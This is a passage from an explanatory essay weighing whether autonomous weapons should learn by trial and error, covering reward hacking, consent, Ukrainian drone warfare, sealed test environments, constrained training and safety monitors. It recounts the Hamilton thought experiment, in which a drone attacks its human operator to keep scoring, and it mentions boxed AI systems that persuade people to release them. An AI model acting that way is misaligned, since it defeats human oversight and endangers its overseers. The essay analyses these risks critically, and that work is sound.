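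The responsibility argument applies mainly to learning in combat. If a weapon is deployed in a fixed version, testers can list its known faults and a commander can decide whether to accept them. Matthias's problem could also arise if a learning machine injured a technician on a closed range, but somebody will normally have authorised the trial and set the safety distance. The problem doesn't arise in simulation, because nobody is injured.

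### Scoring well by doing harm

The argument from mistaken objectives is that engineers cannot write a perfect scoring rule, and trial and error is very effective at finding the rule's flaws.

1. Trial-and-error training makes whatever scored well more likely to happen again.
2. The score only approximates what the engineers want.
3. A system that tries enough actions may therefore find some that score well but cause harm.
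4. If the system is a weapon, the harm can include deaths.
5. So nobody should let a weapon search for high-scoring actions where those actions have real effects, or field one without checking what it learned.

The scoring rule described earlier for an interceptor drone, with 100 points for a stop and one point off per second, has such a flaw. Suppose that stopping the missile over open fields takes 20 seconds and earns 80 points, while stopping it over a town takes eight seconds and earns 92. The rule has no penalty for falling debris, so training favours stopping the missile over the town. Engineers can add a penalty for debris that lands on houses, but they have to notice the problem first, and the simulation has to include houses.

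Researchers call this "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". In a related fault, "goal misgeneralization", a system performs well in training but turns out to pursue a different objective in new situations. Colijn and Podar illustrate these ideas with two invented scenarios. In one, a surveillance drone ordered to track enemy movements starts tracking aid convoys. In the other, a system attacks building sites and fireworks after being ordered to reduce the sound of gunfire.

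The best-known story of this kind comes from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. The published highlights, quoted in Willison (2023), described "one simulated test". In this account, a drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave final approval for each strike. The drone had been trained to prefer destroying the sites. It treated the operator's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator.

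The story was a thought experiment from outside the military, according to a later correction reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* had reported it as an actual test. "We've never run that experiment", Hamilton said, adding that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. He still considered the outcome plausible.

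The story is a good example of a badly written scoring rule. Suppose the drone earns ten points for each site it destroys, and the operator refuses three of ten strikes. A drone that obeys will earn 70 points, whereas one that gets rid of the operator and strikes all ten sites will earn 100. This loophole is obvious without a simulation. It is also easy to fix by awarding points only for approved strikes, since a drone without an operator would then earn nothing.

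Even with the faulty rule, the drone would learn to attack its operator only if the simulation allowed the attack, the drone happened to try it, and later strikes could go ahead without approval. A thought experiment can show that a rule rewards the wrong thing, but it takes a training run to find out whether a system exploits the loophole and how often. Nobody ran one, so the story is not evidence of how military software behaves.

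People who favour experiments reply that hidden loopholes are a reason for more trial and error in simulation. If a system attacks its operator in a simulation, the engineers can correct the rule and start again. Without such trials, the fault might first appear in combat. This is a good argument, but simulation reveals only the faults that it can represent and that testers recognise. As Colijn and Podar put it, "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". They also warn that a system might behave well during tests and differently in the field, but for weapons they again rely on an invented scenario.

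Of the four arguments, only this one applies to all four settings. A system can learn a harmful behaviour in simulation and keep it after engineers freeze the software for use in combat. On a closed range or in combat, the system can also injure people while it searches for high-scoring actions. For simulation, the argument supports checking the scoring rule and the results, but not banning the trials.

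### People who never agreed to the trial

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) treats the introduction of a new technology into society as a social experiment, because nobody can reliably predict all its effects. It proposes conditions for making such experiments acceptable, which reflect the principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting persons and being just. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) illustrates the idea by comparing the iPhone with a cancer drug. Society would have required a decade of trials before the drug could be sold, but it required nothing similar for the phone, although the phone's social effects were also uncertain.

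The same reasoning extends to weapons.

1. Exposing people to an action in order to learn what it does is an experiment on them.
2. It is wrong to experiment on people without their consent.
3. A weapon that explores in war exposes people to such actions, and they have not consented.
4. So it is wrong to let a weapon explore in war.

Nobody consents to artillery fire either, so lack of consent counts against learning weapons in particular only if exploration is worse in some way than an ordinary attack. The most plausible difference is that exploration puts some people at extra risk for the benefit of others, since an exploratory shot is usually not the one that the software rates best.

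Suppose the best-known action harms a civilian once in 1,000 engagements, and the less familiar alternatives harm one five times in 1,000. If the weapon explores in 1% of its engagements, the average risk is (0.99 × 0.001) + (0.01 × 0.005) = 0.00104, or 1.04 in 1,000. Over 5,000 engagements, the expected number of civilians harmed rises only from 5 to 5.2. But people near the 50 or so exploratory engagements face five times the usual risk, while the army gets a better weapon and civilians somewhere else may be safer later.

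Simpson and Müller reply to the general point about consent that people constantly impose risks on each other without asking, and that banning this would make much of ordinary life impossible. In their view, the test is whether each person has good reason to accept the risk. They imagine villagers in a valley that floods. A new dam might collapse, but if that danger is smaller than the danger from floods was, each villager is safer. Similarly, civilians in a war would still face danger from a human army if robots weren't used, so they have reason to accept robots if robots would endanger them less. Simpson and Müller call it a "deep and difficult question" whether robots would in fact be safer, and note that technical experts disagree.

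This is a good defence of a fixed weapon that has proved safer than human soldiers, but it works less well for exploration. Simpson and Müller themselves discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman that shows why. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is 40. One policy reduces everyone's risk to 1 in a million, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another reduces the risk for 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raises it for the other million to 1 in 100,000. This leaves 1 + 10 = 11 expected deaths, yet it seems wrong because it endangers some people to protect others.

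Simpson and Müller think robots can avoid this problem. One side's soldiers would no longer be at risk and the other side's civilians would be safer, so the benefits would be unequal but nobody would be worse off. Exploration looks more like the policy that seems wrong, because people near an exploratory shot face extra danger so that later shots go better.

Even if a weapon's exploratory shots were less dangerous than a human army, they would usually fail Simpson and Müller's further requirement that the risk be as low as the technology allows, because the army could reduce it by switching exploration off. There could be an exception if the enemy changes its tactics or camouflage so quickly that a weapon that no longer learns soon becomes more dangerous than one that experiments. However, engineers can often handle such changes by retraining the software on recorded data, as they do in Ukraine,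 without trying out attacks on anyone.

The consent argument applies most directly to learning in combat. Van de Poel's broader idea of an experiment also covers the first uses in war of a weapon that does not learn in use, including front-line trials such as those under the Test in Ukraine scheme. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry that the need to test AI weapons in real combat could lead policymakers to seek out conflicts, though they do not report that this has happened. On a closed range, the consent argument mainly concerns people outside the boundary, because staff can agree to the risk if they are really free to refuse. The argument does not apply to simulation.

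### Should a machine decide to kill at all?

Some opponents of autonomous weapons think the main problem is a lack of respect for human life. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) objects that these weapons would effectively replace human decisions about life and death with "sensors, software and machine processes". On this view, killing a person without any human considering whether to do so is an affront to that person's dignity, however accurate the weapon is. Human Rights Watch (2026) also appealed to human dignity in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots.

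This objection does not depend on whether the weapon learns. A mine is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, and it explodes without anyone having made a decision about the person who steps on it. The objection would also apply to a perfectly predictable robot with a flawless scoring rule, even if a commander accepted full responsibility for it. It hardly applies to a gun that learns to shoot down uncrewed drones, because that gun does not select people as targets. A ban on learning would therefore leave the problem unsolved. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which would address the problem whether or not the weapons learn.

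The objection is about deployment, because simulations and properly run ranges do not involve killing anyone. In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concludes that the case for prohibiting development as well is good enough. But he finds the argument's foundations weaker than critics have sometimes claimed. The argument's strongest form requires the robot itself to be the killer. If the robot is only a means by which people kill, whether using it is disrespectful depends on convention, meaning what people generally regard as respectful treatment of an enemy.

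The ICRC takes the second view in its legal analysis, where it says that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Anyone who agrees cannot simply say that the machine decided to kill. They could say instead that a human decided to kill whoever matched the target profile, without considering the particular person who died. But a gunner who shells a trench may not know who is in it either, so anyone making this argument would still have to explain why an autonomous weapon is worse.

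## Why allow weapons to learn by trial?

Restrictions can also lead to deaths if they stop engineers from finding a fault, or prevent the use of a weapon that would have harmed fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced. But defenders of autonomous weapons have mostly argued for autonomy in general. Only some of their arguments support letting a weapon learn by trial, and fewer support letting it do so in combat.

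### Testing finds faults

Trained networks are opaque, so engineers have to run them many times to find their faults. Suppose a fault appears once in 1,000 engagements. Ten firings on a range have about a 1% chance of revealing it, while 3,000 simulated engagements have about a 95% chance, provided the simulation reproduces the conditions that cause the fault.

If experiments were banned but existing weapons stayed in service, their remaining faults would appear in combat. Known faults would also be hard to repair safely, because engineers need trials to check that a correction works and has not broken something else.

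Trial and error is also useful for testing. Testers can let a second program control the simulated enemy and reward that program each time the weapon makes a mistake. The program will search for the weapon's weaknesses and may find combinations of weather, angle and camouflage that no person would have thought to try.

This argument supports tests by people and exploration inside a computer. It does not support letting a weapon try out attacks in combat, because an army can find many of the same faults by recording what a fixed weapon does and having engineers study the recordings. No test fully reproduces a war, so the first use of any weapon is partly a trial, as defenders of learning in combat could point out. But an army can start with a few copies of a fixed version, in places without civilians, and expand only if the records are good.

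### Could machines spare more civilians than soldiers do?

The best-known argument for autonomous weapons starts from how badly people behave in war. The roboticist Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, lists reasons why soldiers commit war crimes, including revenge for heavy losses, inexperience, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count. He cites a 2006 survey by the US Army's surgeon general in which 17% of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq said that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents, and fewer than half said they would report a colleague for unethical behaviour.

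Arkin gives six reasons why machines might do better. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of the target. It may eventually have better sensors than a person. It feels no fear or anger. It does not have to ignore information that contradicts what it expects, a failing that some blame for the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. A robot that works alongside soldiers could also record their conduct, which might make them behave better.

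In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that even imperfect robots would save lives if they performed better than soldiers. He thinks there might then be a moral duty to use them. But he expects this to happen "not soon and not easily", and he wants armies to introduce such weapons gradually and in narrow situations. He also supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards. His position is therefore compatible with restricting deployment, as long as research continues.

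Arkin's first reason is probably his best, but it does not require autonomy. The pilot of a remote-controlled drone is not in danger either and can also wait. Arkin acknowledges that crews of such drones have still caused wrongful deaths, and he takes this as a sign that the human is the problem. The problem could equally be poor information, and a robot would need good information too.

Arkin's laboratory designed a weapon that adapts during a mission. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes an "ethical governor", a program that checks every attack the robot's control software proposes against written prohibitions. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside an area where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the proposed strike because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property.

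A second component, the "ethical adaptor", responds to the results of attacks. After each strike it compares the actual damage with the damage predicted, and adds points to a running total if the result was worse than expected. The designers call this total "guilt", though they stress that the robot feels nothing. In their example, a bomb that the robot expected to harm no civilians kills two and badly damages a building. The calculation adds 2 points for the deaths, 50 because the deaths exceeded what the target justified, and 25 because the damage did too. It then multiplies the sum by 0.75, a factor that depends on the importance of the mission:

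0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75

As the total rises, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first, and at 100 it loses all of them. A second strike with the same result would bring the total to 115.5, so the robot could then do only reconnaissance. The total never falls during a mission. Only a review after the mission, or an operator who explicitly accepts responsibility, can restore the weapons.

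This design answers part of the ICRC's objection to learning weapons, because events in combat can take options away from the robot but can't give it a new kind of attack. However, the adaptor counts only casualties that someone notices. In the example, ground troops discovered the two deaths. If the robot had been far from friendly troops and its own sensors had missed the bodies, it would have kept those weapons.

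The governor has a similar weakness, because it relies on other software to identify the target. Arkin and colleagues concede that existing technology could not recognize targets accurately enough in most situations. They tested the system only in simulation and chose the point values arbitrarily. Arkin told Hyman, a technology writer, that he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use the system.

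Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, goes further than Arkin and argues that a weapon that learns might comply with the law better if no human had to approve its attacks. Hua's main example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human, partly because it found moves that people would have dismissed. A future weapon might similarly find ways to attack that kill fewer civilians. Suppose it plans to strike target X, which will kill ten civilians, but a human supervisor overrides it and picks target Y, which looks safer but in fact kills more. (The printed article has Y killing fewer than ten, evidently a slip, since the argument only works if Y kills more.) Hua concludes that in such a case, the legal duty to take constant care to spare civilians could require keeping the human out of the decision.

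AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence for letting weapons learn in combat. The rules of Go are completely known, the final score is exact, and a lost game harms nobody, so the program could explore freely. It learned in what amounts to a perfect simulation. A weapon has no exact score for civilian harm, and the people who could provide one may be dead or behind enemy lines.

The example of the two targets also depends on the software being right. A supervisor who sees a strange choice cannot easily tell whether it is a brilliant move or a mistake that the scoring rule happened to reward. Hua quotes the legal scholar Peter Margulies, who calls it "an empirical question" whether human input protects civilians or endangers them. Testing the weapon with and without supervisors would answer it. Hua recommends training and testing such weapons with many different operators, and thinks human control matters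 most during design and testing. These experiments would be demanding, but people would run them before the weapon reached a battlefield.

Neither author provides measurements showing that a machine distinguishes civilians from combatants better than soldiers do. The success rates reported from Ukraine do not show this either, because they mostly measure whether a drone hits what a person chose. CSIS also reports that software has extended the range of target recognition in combat from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre, and that it reduces the effects of fatigue and stress on operators. These are real advantages, but recognising vehicles from further away does not necessarily reduce mistakes about which ones are military. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports a claim by Ukraine's ministry that its software can tell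 real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but this is an official description rather than a measured error rate.

A useful trial would show soldiers and software the same scenes and count both missed targets and civilians mistaken for targets. A single accuracy figure would not be enough. Suppose the software recognises 90% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a road with 100 military and 900 civilian vehicles, it will pick out 90 correctly and nine wrongly, so one attack in eleven would hit civilians. If only ten of the 1,000 vehicles are military, the same software will pick out nine correctly and about ten wrongly, so more than half the attacks would hit civilians. A fair comparison therefore has to specify where the soldiers or software would be fighting.

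### The enemy changes

A weapon with fixed software may pass every test and still become less effective as the enemy adapts to it. In June 2026 the broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Russia had painted vivid stripes on military trucks, apparently to confuse the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the stripes make a truck unlike any picture in the training data. Engineers would have to retrain the software on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint. Recent pictures already showed a truck with swirls instead of stripes.

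It is not clear how well the paint works. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) points out that this depends on the drone's software and sensors, including whether it has a thermal camera, since ordinary paint may not hide a warm engine. Humphreys thinks a person can easily see through the disguise. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) says that people still fly the drones remotely on the battlefield, and a spokesman for Brave1 told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. If so, the paint mostly makes the software less helpful to the operator. The paint would matter much more for a drone that chose its own targets.

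Those who favour weapons that learn in combat argue that an army cannot wait for engineers at home to update its weapons each time the enemy changes its camouflage. However, a fixed system can cope with many changes if its designers expected them. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that finds its position without satellite signals by comparing its camera images with stored satellite images. This lets it cope with jamming without learning anything new.

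The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that people still have to retrain the software after unexpected changes. So the practical question is how much faster a weapon could adapt without those people, and what would be lost.

### One case: a new decoy

Suppose an army has forty drones that search an area for missile launchers, bomb them and fly home. The enemy sets out inflatable launchers with heaters inside, and the drones start bombing those. Such decoys are cheap and can fool people too. UNITED24 Media's *How this 100-year-old war trick is outsmarting Russian drones in Ukraine* describes inflatable launchers that drone operators attacked as if they were real. The army could let the drones learn from their own attacks, have engineers retrain the software and approve a new version, or withdraw the drones.

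Withdrawal is the fastest option because it takes effect as soon as the order arrives. Learning in the field takes longer because the drones first need examples. If the software needs 2,000 pictures of the decoys, and each drone meets two decoys a day and gets ten useful pictures of each, one drone alone would need 100 days to collect enough. All forty drones sharing their pictures would need two and a half days. Training might take another half day, for a total of three days.

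Engineers who receive the same pictures can train a new version just as quickly. If they then spend two days testing it, the drones will be ready after five days instead of three. These times are invented, and a method that learned from fewer pictures would shorten both. But either way, leaving people out mainly saves the army the time they would have spent on the test.

Those two days matter because of how the drones would learn. A drone cannot see whether a launcher was real, so it needs a sign it can observe. A real launcher full of missiles usually burns when a bomb hits it, and a balloon usually does not, so the designers might reward attacks that cause a large fire. Civilian fuel tankers also burn, so drones that explored other targets could learn that attacking tankers scores well. The enemy could also teach the drones that the decoys are real by putting a can of petrol inside each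 balloon.

Engineers could make the same mistake with their training data, but the test gives them a chance to notice. They can run the new version on pictures of civilian vehicles and might find that it mistakes 3% of them for military ones, up from 1%. On the road with 990 civilian vehicles, it would pick about 30 wrong targets instead of ten, so they would not release it. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, gave RFE/RL a similar warning about software that learns to recognise military buses and then treats school buses as military too. The test works only if it includes pictures of tankers and buses.

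Retraining is risky too, because the old version may keep bombing decoys for five days, endangering anyone who lives near them. The army can withdraw the drones during that time, but then the real launchers will keep firing, and commanders may use artillery instead, which could be worse for civilians. As a compromise, operators could choose the targets while the engineers work. This requires a radio link, and it would work better for the striped trucks, which people recognise easily, than for the balloons.

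The options also differ in who is responsible for a mistake. If an engineer approves version 8 and it attacks a tanker, investigators can find out who approved it, what the tests covered and whether they left out tankers. Somebody would also have to decide whether version 8 needs a new legal review. If the drones taught themselves to attack tankers, nobody approved that behaviour, and investigators can ask only why the commander used a weapon that could learn it. A commander who withdraws the drones is responsible for that decision and for whatever the army uses instead.

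Learning in the field looks most attractive when the enemy changes its decoys very quickly, but even then the gain can be small. If a new type appears every four days, a five-day retraining cycle will never catch up. Drones that need three days to learn would be up to date for only one day in four, and they would have skipped the test to achieve that. The case for letting weapons learn is better if they need only minutes, can tell reliably whether they were right, and cannot hurt civilians when they are wrong. A ship's gun that learns to ignore a new kind of false radar echo over open sea might meet these conditions, but drones that hunt for launchers near public roads would not.

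### Falling behind a rival

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, argue that armed forces will have little choice but to adopt autonomous weapons. An enemy can jam or hack the link between a drone and its operator, and a human may be too slow for future combat. Military planners often describe fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side gains the initiative. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a force without fully autonomous weapons would give up that initiative. They also warn that a ban based on speculation could rule out weapons that would have harmed fewer civilians.

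When they wrote, they could say that no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage. Since then Russia has probably fielded the V2U. *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, from the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, reports that another Russian drone, the Geran-4, which was unveiled in 2026, detects and strikes targets on its own. It is therefore reasonable to worry that a rival will go ahead.

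This worry is mainly about autonomy, however, because a weapon that does not learn in combat can also work without a radio link and react faster than a person. A country that banned only learning in combat would give up the time saved on tests, which is two days in the decoy example. No published account shows that a rival has a weapon with this advantage.

Even if learning in combat were a large advantage, countries might be better off if none of them allowed it. Suppose two countries each rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each would most like to be the only one with learning weapons (4), then for neither to have them (3), then for both to have them (2), and would least like to be the only one without them (1). Each country does better by fielding them whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't field them and 2 instead of 1 if the other does.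 So both field them and get 2, although both could have had 3. With these preferences, a country would do worse by holding back alone, but both would benefit from an agreement that each could verify.

Whether real governments have these preferences depends on whether both would be worse off if both had learning weapons. One reason to think so is that a government that fears its rival will deploy them first has a reason to skip testing, and its own troops may be among the victims. Another is that the weapons could escalate a conflict. Imagine two navies whose patrol boats face each other during a ceasefire. One side's boats have learned to fire warning shots whenever a boat turns towards them, and the other side's boats have learned to turn towards any boat that fires. The first exchange of fire could be over before an officer on either side knew about it. Schmitt and Thurnher count speed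 as an advantage in war, but it would also leave less time to prevent a war.

Restraint may also be in a country's own interest. Learning weapons could turn out to be so unreliable that a country would rather have none, even if its rival had some.

### Copies of the enemy's weapons

Defenders need practice targets. The Lowdown Blog (2026) reproduces a news report from a launch site in a pine forest in central Ukraine, where a team flew a lightweight replica of the Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone. Ukraine uses small interceptor drones against Shaheds, and according to the report, AI-guided interceptors had made dozens of strikes since the previous November. When an interceptor misses a replica, engineers can learn from the failure without leaving a town undefended.

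A simple replica will not always be enough. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Russia put a real air-to-air missile on a Shahed in late 2025 and later fitted others with dummies, so that the defenders would waste effort on drones that looked especially dangerous. Engineers who want interceptors to tell the two apart have to build both kinds. If an enemy fielded attack drones that learned, the defenders would need an opponent that also learned, because a replica that always behaved the same way would prepare them only for the enemy's last version.

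This is a strong argument against banning development altogether, because a country that obeyed such a ban could be unprepared for an attacker that ignored it. But it does not justify using the replicas in war. A replica can serve this purpose on a closed range or in simulation, without a warhead, and a limit on deployment or on exploration in combat would not prevent that. A treaty could also explicitly exempt work on countermeasures.

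Such an exception would be easier to abuse with software than with aircraft. Inspectors could count replica airframes and check that they carry no explosives. But once engineers have trained software to fly a replica past the best available defences, they can copy the software into armed drones, perhaps in an afternoon if the hardware matches.

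## What is a sealed test environment, and does it hold?

A sealed environment is a simulation, isolated computer network or closed range where nothing a system does can affect anyone outside. Ukrainian teams who practise against a replica Shahed use a simple version. The broader proposal is to allow a weapon to experiment as much as its makers want, but only inside such an environment. People who want to limit learning weapons and people who want to develop them could both accept this, provided that the environment stays sealed and that they can afford it.

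### Six steps from simulation to the field

The drone from the decoy example, which searches for missile launchers, bombs them and flies home, would go through the following steps.

1. Engineers let the software learn in simulation. It can explore millions of attacks there, and a mistake costs only computing time.
2. They load the trained software onto the drone's own computer and feed it simulated camera images, on a network with no outside connection. Engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop testing. It can expose faults that a fast desktop machine hides, such as a small chip that falls behind when many vehicles appear at once.
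3. They fly the drone on a closed range, first with inert bombs of the right weight and shape, then with live ones. An inert bomb in the wrong place can still hurt someone, but it does not explode.
4. They freeze the software. The drone can no longer learn, and a digital fingerprint lets anyone check later that it carries exactly the version the testers examined.
5. An official reads the test results and decides whether to release this version, and for which targets and areas.
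6. Drones in the field record what their sensors detect but do not learn from it. Engineers bring the recordings back inside the seal, retrain the software there and put the new version through the earlier steps. It may also need a new legal review.

This order puts the least damaging failures first. In the strictest version of the proposal, the drone stops exploring after the first step, and the range trials only measure what it has learned. A looser version lets it keep learning on the range, because no simulator reproduces wind, dust and camera glare exactly. The range then needs much stronger safeguards, since the drone will try actions with unknown results, some of them with live bombs.

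Flight-test programmes already follow the early steps. The X-62A, the modified F-16 that flew the 2023 dogfight, took part in Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Teams in the programme had to work through software simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests before any live flight, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025).

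*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for flights with a neural-network controller, illustrates what a closed range involves. The test may begin only after a human pilot has entered the range, and it must end before the pilot orders the aircraft out. The aircraft stay between a minimum and maximum altitude and fly only in clear weather. A safety pilot watches throughout, ready to take control, and the team simulates every scenario before flying it.

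### Where the idea comes from

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" of how to run an untrusted program so that it cannot leak data to anyone else. Writers on AI safety later asked how to confine highly capable AI systems, which they called "boxing". One of their worries was that such a system might persuade somebody to let it out. That is a reason for the official in step 5 to rely on test results and not on anything the software reports about itself.

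Research on "safe exploration" began with a more practical problem, that a robot learning by trial and error can break itself or hurt someone. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call exploration safe if the system never enters an undesirable state. They point out that this requires outside knowledge. A robot that knows nothing about cliffs can learn about them only by falling off one. In some earlier work, a human teacher supplied this knowledge by suggesting safe actions at dangerous moments.

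The damage a system does while it learns also matters. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) measures this with the cost rate, the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. Suppose two drones reach the same skill after 100,000 steps, but one leaves its permitted zone 20 times and the other 2,000 times. If each exit counts as a cost of 1, their cost rates are 0.0002 and 0.02. This difference doesn't matter in a simulation, but it could determine whether a trial goes ahead on a range with a village beyond the fence.

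### A limit on average harm

Engineers can restrict what a system learns by keeping two scores. The reward measures success and the cost measures damage. Training then looks for the behaviour with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a bound, d:

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

E stands for the expected value, the average over many runs. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) uses the same standard, and counts a system's behaviour as safe if its expected cost is below the limit. A common training method turns the limit, d, into a penalty with weight λ, and maximises E[reward] − λ(E[cost] − d). The weight rises while the average cost is above d, so the system gives up some reward to reduce the damage.

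A system can keep its average damage within a limit and still far exceed that limit in some runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a limit of 25. A system does no damage in 90 runs out of 100 and 100 units of damage in each of the other ten. The average is (90 × 0 + 10 × 100) / 100 = 10, well within the limit, although the damage in one run in ten is four times the limit. Tetteh and Fleming therefore also measure the average damage in the worst tenth of runs, which is 100 in this example.

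For a weapon, even that may not be enough. Suppose the cost is the number of civilians harmed, with a limit of 0.05 per mission on average. In 1,000 missions, version A of the software harms one civilian in each of 40 missions, while version B harms 40 civilians in one mission and nobody in the rest. Both average 0.04, so both meet the limit and the training method doesn't favor either. They also have the same average over the worst tenth of missions, 0.4. The difference shows up only in a smaller group, such as the worst ten missions, where A averages one civilian and B averages four. Testers who simulated only 100 missions would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the mission in which B harms 40 people.

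Tetteh and Fleming tried five standard training methods on simulated robots that had to reach targets while avoiding hazards. The worst tenth of runs had safety penalties between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. The paper's title makes the methods sound slightly better than they were, because nearly all of the results also broke the limit on average. The one that met it had an average penalty of 19 against a limit of 25, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. It also earned a reward of only about 3, compared with about 25 for the best methods on the same task.

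Stricter limits did not help on courses crowded with hazards, where the robots' reward fell towards zero and the worst runs stayed far over the limit. On two tasks where simulated robots had to run without exceeding a set speed, several methods did keep the worst runs within the limit without ruining performance. One was to train the robot against a lower limit than the real one. Tetteh and Fleming think the difference depends on whether the robot can regularly finish a run that is both safe and successful. If the same is true of weapons, such limits would work better for a ship's gun over open sea than for a drone over a town, where targets and civilians may be in the same street. But this is only a guess, because the experiments used simple robots in a simulator.

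*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tries to control rare disasters more directly. It compares the whole spread of harm across runs with a spread that engineers have declared acceptable. When the two differ too much, training ignores the reward and works only on reducing harm. The paper reports fewer and milder violations during training, though not zero. The method counts every run over the limit as equally bad, so with a limit below one civilian death, a mission that killed one civilian would count the same as one that killed 40. The method could make such missions rarer, but it would not train the software to choose fewer deaths over more once the limit is passed.

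### A monitor that blocks forbidden actions

A limit on cost influences what the software learns, but it does not block particular actions. To block them, engineers can add a separate program, which Alshiekh and colleagues call a "shield", that checks each command before it takes effect. Before training starts, engineers write down the rules and a rough model of the surroundings, and a computer works out which actions could lead to a violation. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the learner choose and replace the action only if it would break a rule. It works the same way during and after training, however badly the learner is doing.

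The system in the earlier example makes 5,000 decisions and explores in 1% of them, or about 50. A shield could replace any exploratory choice that would take a drone out of its zone or release a bomb, and the drone could still try different routes and camera angles.

The shield has to act well before the system reaches a limit. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. A drone that needs 100 metres to turn round must start turning at least 100 metres inside the boundary. If the engineers' model gives 100 metres but a tailwind makes it 130, the drone will cross the boundary by 30 metres even though the shield worked as designed.

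A shield also needs rules that a simple device can check, such as not crossing a line on a map. Such a device can't check "never hit a civilian" by itself, because other software has to recognise civilians first. Arkin's ethical governor had the same weakness.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor of this general type on the X-62A in September 2024. Their system, called Guardrails, does not switch abruptly from the pilot to an autopilot but mixes the two:

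command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here λ is the monitor's share of control (not the λ in the training method above), h is the remaining safety margin and β is a positive number that the engineers choose. To find the margin, the computer keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft immediately began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. With β set to 1, the monitor has 5% of the control at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1, and all of it when the margin reaches zero.

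The pilot had instructions to try to break the limits. In one test he tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to dive below a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. In others he flew at the edge of a forbidden area and repeatedly rolled towards it. Guardrails completed all 14 planned tests. The aircraft did exceed its acceleration limits by fractions of a g, because its control surfaces responded in a more complicated way than the simplified model assumed. Singletary, who also runs a company that develops this kind of safety software, and his colleagues acknowledge that their safety guarantees depend on the model.

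A human pilot gave the commands in all of these flights. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related monitor supervising a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. Once the monitor was tuned, the simulated aircraft stayed within its limits. A pilot trying to break the rules is a fairly good substitute for faulty software, since the monitor checks commands regardless of who gave them. But a pilot can try only a few dozen tricks in a week of flying, while a system that learns for hundreds of thousands of simulated hours, as Centaur did, could find a gap that no pilot would think of.

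### Accidents on ranges and at sea

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at the Lohatla training centre in South Africa. The gun, which the army had used since 1991, did not learn, but the exercise followed the same principle as step 3, with harmless practice before live ammunition. The regiment had trained without ammunition from 10 September, and this was the battery's first day with live rounds.

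The defence minister, Lekota, later told parliament about the accident (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). He said that eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, facing ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. The crews had set the guns to manual, which means they aim the barrel and then clamp it in place. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others went on firing. When its crew started again, the gun swung left, towards the rest of the row, and fired 15 to 20 rounds in less than a second.

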